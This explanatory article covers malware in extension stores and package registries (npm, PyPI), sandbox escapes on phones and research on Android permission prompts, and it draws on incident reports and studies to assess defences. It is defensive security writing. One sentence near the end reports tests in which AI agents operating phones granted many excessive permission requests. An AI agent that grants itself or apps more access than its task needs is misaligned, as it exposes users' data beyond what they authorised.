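Even full compliance leaves two gaps. A reviewer who has all the code may still not recognise that it is malicious, and the Cyberhaven attacker sent the malicious version through the store. An extension can also display a web page from its owner's server, and the owner can change that page at any time without submitting an update. SecurityWeek describes 30 extensions, with over 260,000 downloads, that posed as AI assistants. At least one filled the screen with a page from a remote server, so the attackers could change what users saw after the store had approved the extension.

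Manifest V3 also requires developers to list the sites an extension requests access to separately from the browser functions it uses. Chrome users can restrict an extension to particular sites, or let it read a page only when they click its icon. The browser enforces these limits while the extension runs. A discount finder restricted to three online shops can't read the user's email, even if a criminal later buys the extension.

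But the user has to set the limit, and people often accept whatever access a program requests. Many harmless extensions also need access to every site. This was the most common site permission among the harmless extensions Hsu and colleagues examined, and half of the ten most popular extensions were content blockers, which don't work well without it.

Limiting an extension to certain sites also doesn't control what it does on those sites. Fifteen of the 30 fake AI assistants targeted Gmail and sent the text of people's emails to outside servers, which a real email assistant might also do to write a reply.

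## Can package registries find malware by scanning?

Programmers install third-party tools too, mostly packages, which are ready-made code that they build into their own programs. JavaScript programmers get them from a registry called npm, and Python programmers from one called PyPI. Anyone can publish on either, and a new release becomes available almost at once, with no reviewer checking it first.

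A package normally runs with all the authority of the programmer who uses it, which may include access to the keys to her company's servers. Many packages also include install scripts, which can run before she uses the package. Until July 2026, npm ran these scripts automatically during installation.

Packages also depend on other packages, so installing one can bring in dozens more by people the programmer has never heard of. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* that the average npm package relies on 79 others. The registry has more than 3.5 million packages, far too many for human reviewers to read.

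### How scanners look for malware

Like the app stores' scanners, package scanners may compare code with known malware, search it for suspicious patterns or test-run it. Others use machine-learning classifiers trained on past examples, or use language models to assess the code's purpose.

All of them have trouble telling malicious packages from harmless ones because both use the same functions. For example, the same line of code can start another program to finish installing a package or to let an attacker in. Guo and colleagues tested 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. The table shows some of their results, with false-positive rates calculated from their figures.

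| Detector | Method | Malware caught | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| Packj, trace mode | test run | 95.5% | 63.9% |
| GuardDog | rules that follow data through the code | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SAP, decision tree | machine learning | 65.6% | 0.07% |
| SocketAI | language model judging the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |
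| IntelGuard | language model comparing the code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |

SocketAI and IntelGuard ran on the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the large gap between them comes from how they used it. SocketAI prompted the model to challenge its own conclusions, which led it to drop many correct detections. Much stronger models now exist and would probably do better.

The results may still overstate how well the detectors work. About 80% of the malware made no attempt to avoid detection, which Guo and colleagues attribute to npm's lack of mandatory scanning before publication. If npm started blocking whatever these detectors flag, attackers would have a reason to hide their code better. The decision tree caught 87% of malware from 2021 but only 39% from 2023, because attackers had begun writing short, plain code that looked like legitimate code. On the other hand, popular packages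 trigger more false alarms than typical ones, so the false-positive rates would probably be lower across the whole registry.

### Why registries need so few false alarms

Because most packages are harmless, even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a registry receives 20,000 releases a day, of which 20 are malicious. Its scanner catches 95% of the malicious releases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is slightly better than IntelGuard managed. It would raise about 219 alarms a day, 200 for harmless releases and only 19 (9%) for malicious ones.

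If the false-positive rate were 0.01%, the scanner would raise 21 alarms a day, two of them false, so 90% would be real. The person checking the alarms would have less than a tenth of the work, though the scanner would catch no more malware than before.

PyPI's administrators considered even a 0.01% false-positive rate too high, according to *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022). The paper draws on interviews with two people from PyPI's maintainer community and an academic who studies malicious packages. PyPI was then receiving about 20,000 releases and removing about 20 malicious packages a week. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, at roughly a minute each. The real malware alone used up that time, which helps explain why the administrators wanted so few false positives. The sample is small,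 but fewer than ten people worked directly on malware scanning at PyPI.

The scanners of the time could not reliably tell malware from harmless packages. PyPI introduced its own scanner in 2020 and disabled it two years later. Vu and colleagues tested it and two others, first on only the file that runs during installation. PyPI's scanner had the lowest false-positive rate, but it still flagged 15% of randomly chosen harmless packages and caught only 59% of the malicious ones. When the scanners searched every Python file, all three flagged popular harmless packages more often than malicious ones. One scanner raised 124,267 alerts about a single popular package.

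More recent results are much better. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a detector that checked all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five and a half weeks. It flagged 144, or about 26 a week, which one person could easily check. Of those, 113 were malicious, so the false-positive rate was about 0.05%. Most of the false alarms were people's test uploads, and a few were pranks. The trial doesn't show how much malware the detector missed, because nobody examined the packages it passed.

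PyPI leaves most of the scanning to outsiders. Security companies and researchers run their own scanners, weed out the false alarms and report the rest, often in return for publicity. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from people it trusts, and their reports can trigger an automatic quarantine, which stops further downloads.

### How long malicious packages last

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) studied 174 malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019. On average, they were available for 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. Half were reported within 67 days, but a few went unreported for years. The longest to go unreported, at 1,216 days, was an abandoned package that an attacker had taken over. The researchers had identified 469 malicious packages but could obtain only these 174, so the averages are rough.

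Some malicious packages still stay up for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole login details for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Arghire reported in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (October 2026) that attackers had published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023.

These are small numbers for a registry with seven billion downloads a week. PyPI's administrators told Vu and colleagues that many malicious packages have almost no downloads, except by services that automatically copy the whole registry. Hijacked packages are a much bigger problem because they already have users. Databricks, a data and AI company, examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Only 7% were hijacked, but these accounted for over 99% of the downloads,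 according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. The download figures were monthly snapshots, so they probably include many downloads of harmless versions. Even so, as with browser extensions, a scanner with a high detection rate does little to protect users if it misses the packages with the most users.

### Worms and hijacked packages

*Supply chain attacks in the AI era* reports that npm's first self-replicating worm, Shai-Hulud, appeared in September 2025. The worm stole login details from the computers of developers who installed an infected package, then used those details to publish infected versions of the developers' own packages. Each victim who maintained a package could therefore spread the worm to all its users without further action by the worm's makers.

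Registries now often catch hijacked packages within hours, but popular packages reach many people in that time. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting programs to language models. They had obtained a publishing key through a compromise involving Trivy, a security scanner. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package about 2 hours 30 minutes after the upload. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. For a second hijacked package, telnyx, the trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine, but the quarantine still took 3 hours 42 minutes.

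On March 31, attackers used a stolen npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular package for communicating with web servers. On May 11, they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites, in six minutes (InfoQ (2026)). Outsiders noticed within about 20 minutes. In June, attackers put back doors in 32 official npm packages from the software company Red Hat (Mascellino (2026), *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*).

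The largest attack of the year was probably ChainDrop, a worm related to Shai-Hulud that struck in August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that it infected more than 400 packages with a combined two billion monthly installations. The installation figure measures how popular the packages were, not how many computers the worm reached. Counts of the infected packages vary. The Russian news report *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026) lists 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites a count from the security company Aikido that is three times as high.

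### Maintainers can be deceived

A package's maintainers know its code better than any outside reviewer, but attackers can gain their trust. In 2024 an attacker planted a back door in XZ Utils, compression software that many Linux systems include, after working for a long time to win its maintainer's trust. The maintainer had reason to think that a helpful colleague had written the code. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) points out that such code reaches users as an ordinary new version.

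In 2018 somebody asked the developer of event-stream, an npm package, to let him take over its maintenance, and the developer agreed. The new owner added code to steal Bitcoin. Nobody discovered it for nearly two months, even though the package had about 1.5 million downloads a week and 1,600 other packages depended on it.

### Making it harder to publish malware

Many hijackings start with a stolen publishing key, which may work for months after the theft. Trusted publishing replaces these keys with short-lived ones. The registry agrees to accept releases from a particular automated build system, which receives a new key for each release. Each key expires soon after the release, so an old one is useless to a thief. GitHub, which runs npm, calls removing long-lived keys from build systems the most important thing developers can do to disrupt these attacks.

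But trusted publishing only confirms which build system sent a release. If attackers get into that system, the registry accepts their code as genuine. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* records that this happened to TanStack, whose malicious releases came through its real trusted-publishing link. ChainDrop's first malicious release also came through trusted publishing.

Since May 2026 npm has offered staged publishing, which holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from their phone. This would make it much harder to publish 84 malicious versions in six minutes without a maintainer noticing. But it is optional, and it wouldn't have stopped the new owner of event-stream, who could have approved his own release.

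### Waiting before installing

Programmers can also protect themselves by refusing to install a version until it has been public for some time. Waiting one day would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM and telnyx, which PyPI quarantined within four hours. Pinning, which means installing a fixed version, would have helped as well, since PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version instead.

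Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping packages up to date, and found that only 135 had adopted its optional waiting period in the ten months to April 2026. Most of those that set a general delay chose seven days. In July GitHub made a three-day wait the default. The package installer pnpm has made users wait 24 hours by default since April, according to blog.stephane-robert.info, whereas npm's own installer has the option but it is off by default.

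Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes, so Dependabot lets security updates through immediately. If everyone waited, some malware detection would be lost, since users do some of the reporting (13 users reported LiteLLM to PyPI). But much of the detection would continue, because security companies scan new releases whether or not anyone has installed them.

The greater weakness is that waiting only helps if somebody finds the malware in time. A seven-day wait would not have helped with event-stream, or with most of the packages Ohm and colleagues studied. Waiting works best against hijackings of popular packages, which people tend to discover quickly and which account for most of the downloads.

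### Disabling install scripts

Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm's installer no longer runs the install scripts of a project's dependencies unless the programmer allows them, a change GitHub (2026) announced in June. This should cause little disruption because only about 2% of npm packages have such scripts, though some of those packages are popular. Malicious packages use them far more often. Guo and colleagues found install scripts in 82% of the malicious versions they collected, and Databricks found that attackers had added or changed them in 78% of hijacked versions.

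Attackers can instead put malicious code in the package itself, where it runs once a program loads the package. On July 14, days after the release of npm 12, Microsoft (2026) identified an attack on the AsyncAPI packages that worked this way. Nearly 800 malicious packages that appeared on npm within 48 hours in August also worked this way, according to Loupia (2026) in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) described another such package, which had millions of recorded downloads.

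Disabling install scripts still has some value. The ChainDrop worm relied on an install script in August, so a programmer who had already switched to npm 12 and kept the default would not have triggered it by installing an infected package. But most people install a package to use it, and when they use it, its code runs with their full authority.

### Limiting what a package can do

Deno, a program for running JavaScript, by default prevents the code it runs from reading files, contacting servers or seeing the settings where programmers often store passwords. The programmer can grant each kind of access and limit it to particular folders or servers. Node.js, the most widely used program of this kind, offers similar restrictions, but programmers have to turn them on and, according to its documentation, they don't protect against malicious code.

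Such limits could in principle block a lot of malware. Of the 6,420 malicious versions Guo and colleagues studied, 4,144 collected data and sent it out. A program that resizes photos needs access to one folder and no network, so under Deno a malicious package inside it couldn't read the programmer's keys or send them to a server.

A program that needs broad access is harder to protect, because Deno gives permissions to the whole program, not to each package in it. For example, an online shop has to reach its customer database and the internet, so a package it uses only to format dates can reach them too.

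## What do operating system sandboxes stop, and what gets past them?

Android and iOS put limits like Deno's on every app, and neither the user nor the developer has to turn them on. Each app runs in a sandbox that keeps it out of other apps' data, but a library inside an app shares all of that app's access, as with Deno.

A sandbox also works on apps that nobody has reviewed. Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues explain in *The Android Platform Security Model* (2019) that Google designed Android to let people install apps from any source, and so has to assume that some of the code on a phone is hostile.

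### How phones keep apps apart

On a traditional desktop computer, every program runs under the identity of the person using it, so the Solitaire game in Miller and Shapiro's example could search the player's email. Android instead gives each app its own user ID, as if each were a different person sharing the computer, and runs it in its own process, as the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* describes. Each app also has a private folder. When an app tries to open a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks whether the app's user ID has permission to open it.

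A second set of rules covers the whole system and permits only what it lists. An app can choose to share its own files under the first set, but it can't loosen the second. Since Android 8, a filter has also limited which system calls (requests to the kernel) an app can make.

iOS gets a similar result by a somewhat different method. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, all third-party apps run as the same low-privileged user, but each has its own home directory in a randomly assigned place, and the sandbox stops it from opening files that other apps have stored. Apps also carry entitlements, which are declarations of the protected features they may use, such as iCloud. These are part of what the developer signs, so an app can't give itself a new one while it is running.

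Both systems require apps to go through services to use sensitive functions. An Android app, for example, must request the phone's location from the location service, which checks whether the app's user ID has permission and then grants or denies the request.

### An attempt to read another app's messages

Suppose the note-taking tool from earlier is now a phone app that tries to get the messages in the user's chat app. On Android, it might first try to open the chat app's message file. The kernel blocks this because the file belongs to a different user ID.

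The chat app's developer may have carelessly marked the file as readable by everyone. On older versions of Android, the note-taking app could then have opened it. Android 9 introduced separate system-wide rules for each app, which block the attempt if the developer built the chat app for Android 9 or later.

The note-taking app could also request the messages from the chat app. Android lets apps share data with one another, but the chat app's developer decides what it shares, and a sensible developer won't include private messages.

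The remaining route is through notifications, which often show the text of new messages. Android classifies access to them as riskier than access to the camera or location, so an app can't request it with an ordinary permission prompt. The user has to turn it on in the settings. If the note-taking app persuades her to do that, it can read messages as they arrive, without breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

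On an iPhone, the attempt to open the file fails too. An app can reach data outside its own directory only through services that iOS provides, so it cannot read the chat app's messages unless one of those services supplies them.

Attackers still get at protected data by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox, finding an unguarded route to the same data, or misusing the app's legitimate access.

### Flaws in the sandbox

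To break out of the sandbox on a properly configured Android phone, an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel, according to the Android Open Source Project. The kernel is a large program with many flaws, so Android's designers try to let apps reach as little of it as possible. Mayrhofer and colleagues report that 59% of the kernel flaws within apps' reach involved a single system call, which Android 6 restricted. The restriction also protected users from flaws that nobody had found yet.

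Attackers usually need to use several flaws in sequence, which is called an exploit chain. On a phone, the first flaw might let them run code in the browser, the next might let that code escape the browser's sandbox, and others might give it control of the phone. Some companies sell governments spyware that relies on such chains.

One recent exploit chain, DarkSword, used six flaws to take over iPhones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that spyware companies and suspected state-backed groups had been using it since at least November 2025, against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Victims only had to visit a website, without installing anything, so no marketplace could review the attack. But a malicious app can also carry a sandbox escape, as DroidDream did in 2011.

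An attacker who escapes the sandbox can access almost everything on the device. One program that attackers installed with DarkSword collected iMessage, WhatsApp and Telegram messages, saved passwords, location history, hidden photos and cryptocurrency wallets.

Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025. Apple fixed most of them before iOS 26.3 and the rest in that release. But many people had stayed on iOS 18, some because they disliked the new design of iOS 26, according to Help Net Security's *DarkSword exploit forces Apple to loosen its patching policy*. Apple usually stops updating an old system once a new one is out, but on April 1, 2026, it made a patched version of iOS 18 available for more devices so that these people could get the fixes without upgrading. By then somebody had leaked DarkSword on GitHub, where other attackers could get it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's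 *Apple Expands iOS 18 Security Updates Amid DarkSword Threat*.

The owners of an older exploit chain called Coruna also lost control of it. A former executive at the defence contractor L3Harris Trenchant received a seven-year prison sentence in February 2026 for stealing and selling exploits. Criminals have used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from over 42,000 devices through fake Chinese-language financial websites, according to Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*.

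Criminals can now use these chains on a large scale. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that bought online adverts and attacked iPhones when their owners tapped the adverts. Between May and November 2026, Roshan and Stein linked the operation to more than 480 advertising domains, and it targeted people in over 47 countries.

The number of phones these attacks have infected is hard to estimate. The security company iVerify found 1.07 spyware infections per 1,000 scans by consumers who used its free check, and about 75% of all its detections involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. But people who scan their phones may have a reason to be suspicious, and iVerify sells protection against such attacks. In December 2024 it had reported 2.5 infections per 1,000 devices, but Smalley notes that many of the people checked then were prominent and had reason to suspect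 spyware, so the lower recent figure doesn't mean spyware has become rarer.

Coruna works on iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1 and DarkSword on 18.4 to 18.7, so updating protects people from both. Apple's *Update iOS to protect your iPhone from web attacks* tells users that they are already protected if their software is up to date. In iVerify's scans, companies' phones had an infection rate of 0.7 per 1,000, lower than that of consumers' phones, which iVerify attributes partly to employers forcing updates.

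On November 30, 2026, WhatsApp announced that everyone on a vulnerable version of iOS would have to update over the coming weeks, even if it had seen no sign of an attack on them. Telegram had issued a similar warning days earlier. Neither company named the flaws, but they are probably those exploited by kits like Coruna and DarkSword, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026). WhatsApp can't do much else, since an app depends on the operating system to protect its files.

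Updating does not help against a flaw that Apple doesn't know about yet. In September 2026, Apple fixed one in CoreGraphics, which handles graphics on its systems, after Meta's security team reported it. Attackers had already used it in what Apple called an "extremely sophisticated attack" (Kovacs, 2026, *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*). It was the second such flaw Apple had patched that year (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks on iOS*). The low number suggests that attacks on fully updated iPhones are still rare, although Apple can count only those that somebody notices.

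### Information that leaks by side routes

An app may not need to break the sandbox if the information it wants is also available somewhere without a check. In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) looked for apps that exploited this. They ran 252,864 versions of 88,113 popular Google Play apps, each for ten minutes on a real phone while a program tapped and swiped at random. A modified version of Android recorded what each app did and what it sent over the internet, including most encrypted traffic.

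The researchers then searched the recordings for data that an app had sent without having permission to read it. Whenever they found some, they reverse-engineered the app to see how it had got the data, and searched all the other apps for the same code.

| Data | What it is useful for | Apps that sent it without permission | Apps with code to do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone's unique identity number (IMEI) | tracking | 13 | 159 |
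| The phone's network hardware address | tracking | 42 | 12,408 |
| The Wi-Fi router's hardware address | finding the user's location | 5 | 355 |
| GPS coordinates | finding the user's location | 1 | 1 |

At most 61 apps, or about 0.07%, sent data in this way during the tests, while about 14% contained code that could get the phone's network address. The true number is probably in between, because random tapping misses many of an app's functions, but some of the code may never run and some of the apps had permission anyway. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of apps with the relevant code for the router address, with 5 in its introduction and 355 elsewhere.

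Some of the leaks involved two apps. Libraries from the Chinese companies Baidu and Salmonads saved the phone's identity number in shared storage when their host app had permission to read it. The same library in an app without that permission could then read the number from shared storage, even though neither app exceeded its own permissions. Hong Kong Disneyland's official app was one of those that sent the number to Baidu.

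Other leaks came from an app acting alone and using an unguarded source. One app read location data stored in the user's photos. The 42 apps that sent the phone's network address all got it through Unity, a popular tool for making games, so many of their developers may not have known.

These leaks are much less serious than a sandbox escape. They revealed where people were and allowed companies to track them, but did not expose messages or passwords. The researchers also searched for leaked email addresses, phone numbers and SIM card numbers and found none, but they did not test whether apps could get other private data, such as the contents of another app's files.

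Google can close a side route once it knows about it, and it paid the researchers a bounty for their report. Android 10 restricted apps' direct access to shared storage, which should make it much harder for one app to leave data there for another. Developers could delay the change at first, so it did not take effect everywhere immediately.

Google Play's review could also have caught some of this. All the apps came from its store, and the researchers found the leaks by test-running the apps, which Google's review also does. They only had to check whether an app had sent something it had no permission to read, not judge whether its developer was honest.

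### Harm within the access granted

Many harmful apps don't need to exploit a flaw in the sandbox or find a way around it. The fake Ledger Live app and similar fake wallets in the Snap Store, a marketplace for Linux, asked users for their recovery phrases. An Android app could send those phrases to a server without asking the user for permission. SparkCat did need permission to see users' photos, but users granted it.

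Mayrhofer and colleagues list this problem among the threats to Android. An app can misuse system functions, as spyware does, or imitate another app's screen to get a PIN or password. They point out that the usual signs meant to show users which app they are using don't work well. A sandbox can keep a malicious app from reading the bank app's files, but it can't stop a user from typing her bank password into the malicious app.

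The system can still reduce the harm by granting apps less access. Android 10 and 11 introduced the option to allow some kinds of access only while the user has the app open, or only once. For files such as PDFs, newer versions of Android make an app use the system's file picker, so it receives only the document the user chose, not the whole folder. Miller and Shapiro recommended this design. If photo access had worked this way for SparkCat, a user who sent a photo to customer support would have exposed only that photo.

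Limiting an app's access doesn't help when users hand over secrets themselves. It also does little against an app that needs broad access to work, such as a screen reader for blind people, which has to read what other apps display. Malware often requests the same accessibility permissions.

### Why attackers rarely need to break out

Finding the flaws for an exploit chain and making them work together takes rare skills, and the chain loses much of its value once the phone's maker fixes those flaws, because a single update can protect every phone that installs it. Someone making a fake wallet needs a developer account and a convincing copy of a well-known app. Operating system updates don't fix this kind of fraud, and if the store removes the app, the thief can try again under another name.

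Sandbox escapes have become much easier to get for attackers willing to target phones that haven't been updated. The criminals using Coruna and DarkSword didn't have to find the flaws they exploit on these phones. A working exploit chain against a fully updated iPhone still seems to be scarce, and an attacker who has one risks losing it with each use because somebody may notice and report it, so it makes sense to save it for valuable targets. A fake app is usually enough to steal cryptocurrency from ordinary people.

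A sandbox can be very effective without greatly reducing the total harm. If it blocks an easy way of reading other apps' data, some attackers will give up, but others will switch to asking users for their passwords. Counting sandbox escapes would measure how well the sandbox confines apps, but not how many people lose money to apps that stay inside it.

### What developers lose, and why desktops are different

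Sandboxes also limit honest developers. On iOS, an app can run in the background only through functions that Apple provides. Apps other than Apple's own browser, Safari, generally can't write new code into memory and run it, which browsers do to speed up complex web pages. This restriction makes it harder for an attacker to run code that Apple has not reviewed, but it also puts some competing software at a disadvantage.

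Other useful programs are difficult to build inside a sandbox. An independent backup app can't copy the data of every other app on the phone, and a search app can't look through all the user's messages unless the apps that hold them cooperate. The phone's maker can build such features into the system, so users often have to rely on the maker for them.

Desktop systems have adopted sandboxes only partly. Apple requires them for apps in the Mac App Store but not for apps that people download elsewhere. This is probably mainly because developers had spent decades assuming that a desktop program could open any file its user could. A code editor, for example, may need to open projects anywhere on the disk and start other programs to test those projects.

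Android's history suggests that restricting desktop programs would be disruptive. Android has had sandboxes from the start, but Google applied several of the later restrictions only to apps built for newer versions, so that older apps would keep working. A desktop system would have to exempt far more old software, and people would keep using those unrestricted programs in the meantime.

A malicious program on a desktop can therefore often read the user's files without having to escape a sandbox. The same is true of a tool that an AI agent runs there, unless the agent program adds its own sandbox.

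## Do permission prompts help people refuse harmful requests?

A phone's sandbox blocks an app from the user's contacts, location and photos until the user grants access, usually through a permission prompt. SparkCat's victims had approved such a prompt. Prompts protect people only if they can tell which requests to refuse, and research on Android users suggests this is often difficult.

### From install lists to prompts

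Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions at installation, and the user could either accept them all or cancel. Google avoided prompting users after installation because it expected that people who saw too many prompts would start approving all of them.

To test how well permission lists worked, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions of the app they were installing or had last installed. Of the people they watched, 42% did not know that Android showed a permission list.

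Only 3% of the survey respondents could pick out the correct meanings of three permissions, though the marking was strict and about half of the answers were at least partly right. But when the researchers asked the second group a simpler question, whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge, only 9 of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. This permission mattered because some malware of the time made money by sending texts to premium-rate numbers.

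The lists did help a few. Five of the 25 people could describe an app they had decided not to install because of its permissions, though two of the five understood permissions very poorly. Felt and colleagues hoped the minority who understood permissions might protect everyone else by complaining in reviews.

Android 6 replaced the lists with prompts in 2015 (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026, *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*). Apps now have to request sensitive access when they need it, so users can consider what they were doing when the request appeared. iPhone apps already worked this way. Android 10 and 11 added options to allow some access only while the app is open or only once, and Android 11 also began withdrawing permissions from apps that the user had not opened for a few months.

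### Requests that nobody sees

A person answering a prompt can judge only her situation at that moment, and apps often use their access in other situations. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues lent 36 people phones with a modified version of Android for a week and recorded 27 million requests for protected resources. In 75% of cases, the user had no sign that the app was running, often because the screen was off. Most of these requests were trivial, such as checking for an internet connection.

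At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants what had been on their screens when an app requested more sensitive data, such as their location or text messages. Participants said they would have blocked 35% of these 423 requests. The share was 43% when the app was not visible and 29% when it was. Their most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data.

Asking people every time an app uses a permission would overwhelm them, since apps checked the more sensitive permissions over 200 times an hour for each user. But Wijesekera and colleagues also opposed asking only on first use, because someone who lets an app read their location to find a café may not want it to track them home. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* supports this view, since people who had seen an app use data after they tapped something did not come to expect it to use the same data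 later in the background.

### How often people refuse

*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded about 36,000 permission decisions that 1,719 participants in 10 countries and regions made on their own phones over 30 days. Participants refused 16.7% of requests overall, and Americans refused 12%. Participants refused 27% of unexpected requests and 12% of expected ones.

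Prompts therefore reduce data collection. These participants denied about 6,000 requests in a month. Those with Android 10 limited two-thirds of the location permissions they granted to when the app was open, which rules out much of the unseen access that Wijesekera's participants disliked. People would also have preferred to make 24% of their grants temporary.

The refusal rate is only about half the 35% that people in the earlier study said they would have blocked. This gap is not very surprising, because saying you would have blocked a request has no consequences, whereas refusing a real one may stop a feature from working. Apps also tend to show prompts while they are in use, when people object least.

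Neither study shows whether people were more likely to refuse harmful requests than harmless ones, because the researchers did not compare malicious apps with honest ones. Even among requests that surprised them, participants in the 2021 study granted nearly three-quarters. Clever attackers will also try to avoid surprising people, as SparkCat did by timing its request for photo access well.

The participants may have been more trusting than most people. To join, they had to give the researchers' app accessibility access, one of the most powerful kinds of access on Android.

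### Why a prompt names the data and not the purpose

Android's prompts name the resource an app requests, such as contacts, but don't explain why. The operating system can check which data an app reads, but it can't determine what the developer intends to do with it. iOS requires developers to give a reason and displays it in the prompt, according to *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026). Android developers can give a reason on a separate screen, but they don't have to.

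People are more likely to grant a permission when the request includes an explanation. Cao and colleagues found that participants refused 7% of requests with an explanation and 15% of those without one. This helps users if the explanation is honest, but the developer writes it, and the phone can't check whether it is true.

The wording of a prompt also affects whether people agree to it. Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025), in *The Power of Words*, tested different explanations on 960 people. One gave only a vague reason for camera access, that the app would "work correctly". Another gave a specific reason, scanning documents, and included a promise not to send personal data off the phone. People were more likely to agree to the second and felt better informed and more in control, but a malicious developer can make the same promise.

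Many real apps don't fully explain why they request permissions. *SCOPE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 600 popular Chinese apps and recorded 1,031 permission requests. The apps gave no explanation for 15% of the requests, and 28% of the explanations they did give were incomplete, mostly because they didn't mention that third-party code inside the app also used the data. One navigation app said it needed the user's location to plan routes, but a ByteDance advertising library in the app was also reading it.

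Approving one permission can also give an app access that the user never considered. Android sorts permissions into groups, and once a user has granted one permission in a group, an update can add others without a new prompt. An app that was allowed to read texts could later become able to send them too. Akanji and colleagues confirmed that this still happens on Android 16. Of the more than two million apps they examined with multiple versions, 17% had added a permission from a group they were already using. Apps that antivirus scanners flagged as malware did this somewhat more often, but it is also common among harmless apps.

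Google uses the groups to avoid prompting users too often. But the researchers' tool for notifying users of such changes sent only 23 notifications in 96 days on one phone.

### Habituation

People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which researchers call habituation. Three of the people Felt and colleagues watched said they had stopped looking at permissions. At the time, about 90% of apps showed permission warnings, so a warning did little to help people identify dangerous apps.

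Answering cookie notices every day may also condition people to accept, as *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) suggests. In its experiment, most people chose the less private option, and the researchers found no clear evidence that manipulative designs were the cause.

It is less clear how far habituation explains people's responses to Android's prompts. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, a 2017 study, found that Americans refused 16% of requests, while the Americans in the 2021 study refused 12%. Habituation could explain the drop, but developers may also have become better at making requests people agree with. The 2021 participants who gave reasons for granting a permission mostly said that they wanted a feature or thought the app wouldn't work otherwise. Fewer said that they just wanted the prompt to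 go away.

People may also agree because they are in the middle of something. *Mobile App Runtime Permissions and the Privacy Paradox* (2026) tracked 525 Chinese Android users for two weeks and found that those who worried more about privacy did not refuse more often. People with better digital skills actually granted more permissions. Interviews with 18 users suggested that the skilled ones relied on more features and expected to be able to withdraw permissions later. (AI agents that operate phones are also too ready to agree: four models granted between 21% and 64% of excessive requests in tests reported in *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026).)

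Granting permissions now and withdrawing them later may not work well. In the 2021 study, only about 3% of users' decisions were to withdraw a permission they had already granted. If an app has already copied a user's photos, withdrawing its access does not delete the copies.

Some people have mostly decided before the prompt appears. Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *From Discovery to Decisions*, interviewed 19 American Android users and found that a recommendation from friends or family could outweigh their later doubts about a permission. A marketplace's reputation matters too, since a user who trusts the store may assume someone has already checked whether the app's requests are reasonable.

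### How banking malware gets permission

Accessibility access is the clearest case of a user's consent undoing the sandbox's protection. Android allows users to let an app read and operate the screen so that screen readers and voice controls can work.

If she gives it to a malicious app, the app still can't open her bank app's files, but it can read her balance and login details from the screen and press the buttons that send a payment. It may also be able to press "Allow" on later permission prompts, which would leave her no chance to refuse them.

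Banking trojans, malicious apps that steal from people's bank accounts, have relied on this for years. heise online's *Android 17* names Anatsa and Copybara as examples. Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) suggests that many such trojans do little else.

Android users have to turn on accessibility access in the settings, where they see a warning, rather than through an ordinary prompt. Suppose an app poses as a security update from a user's bank and tells her that she must change this setting to protect her account. This message leads her to expect the warning and gives her an explanation for the request, and people in the studies refused less often when they had either one.

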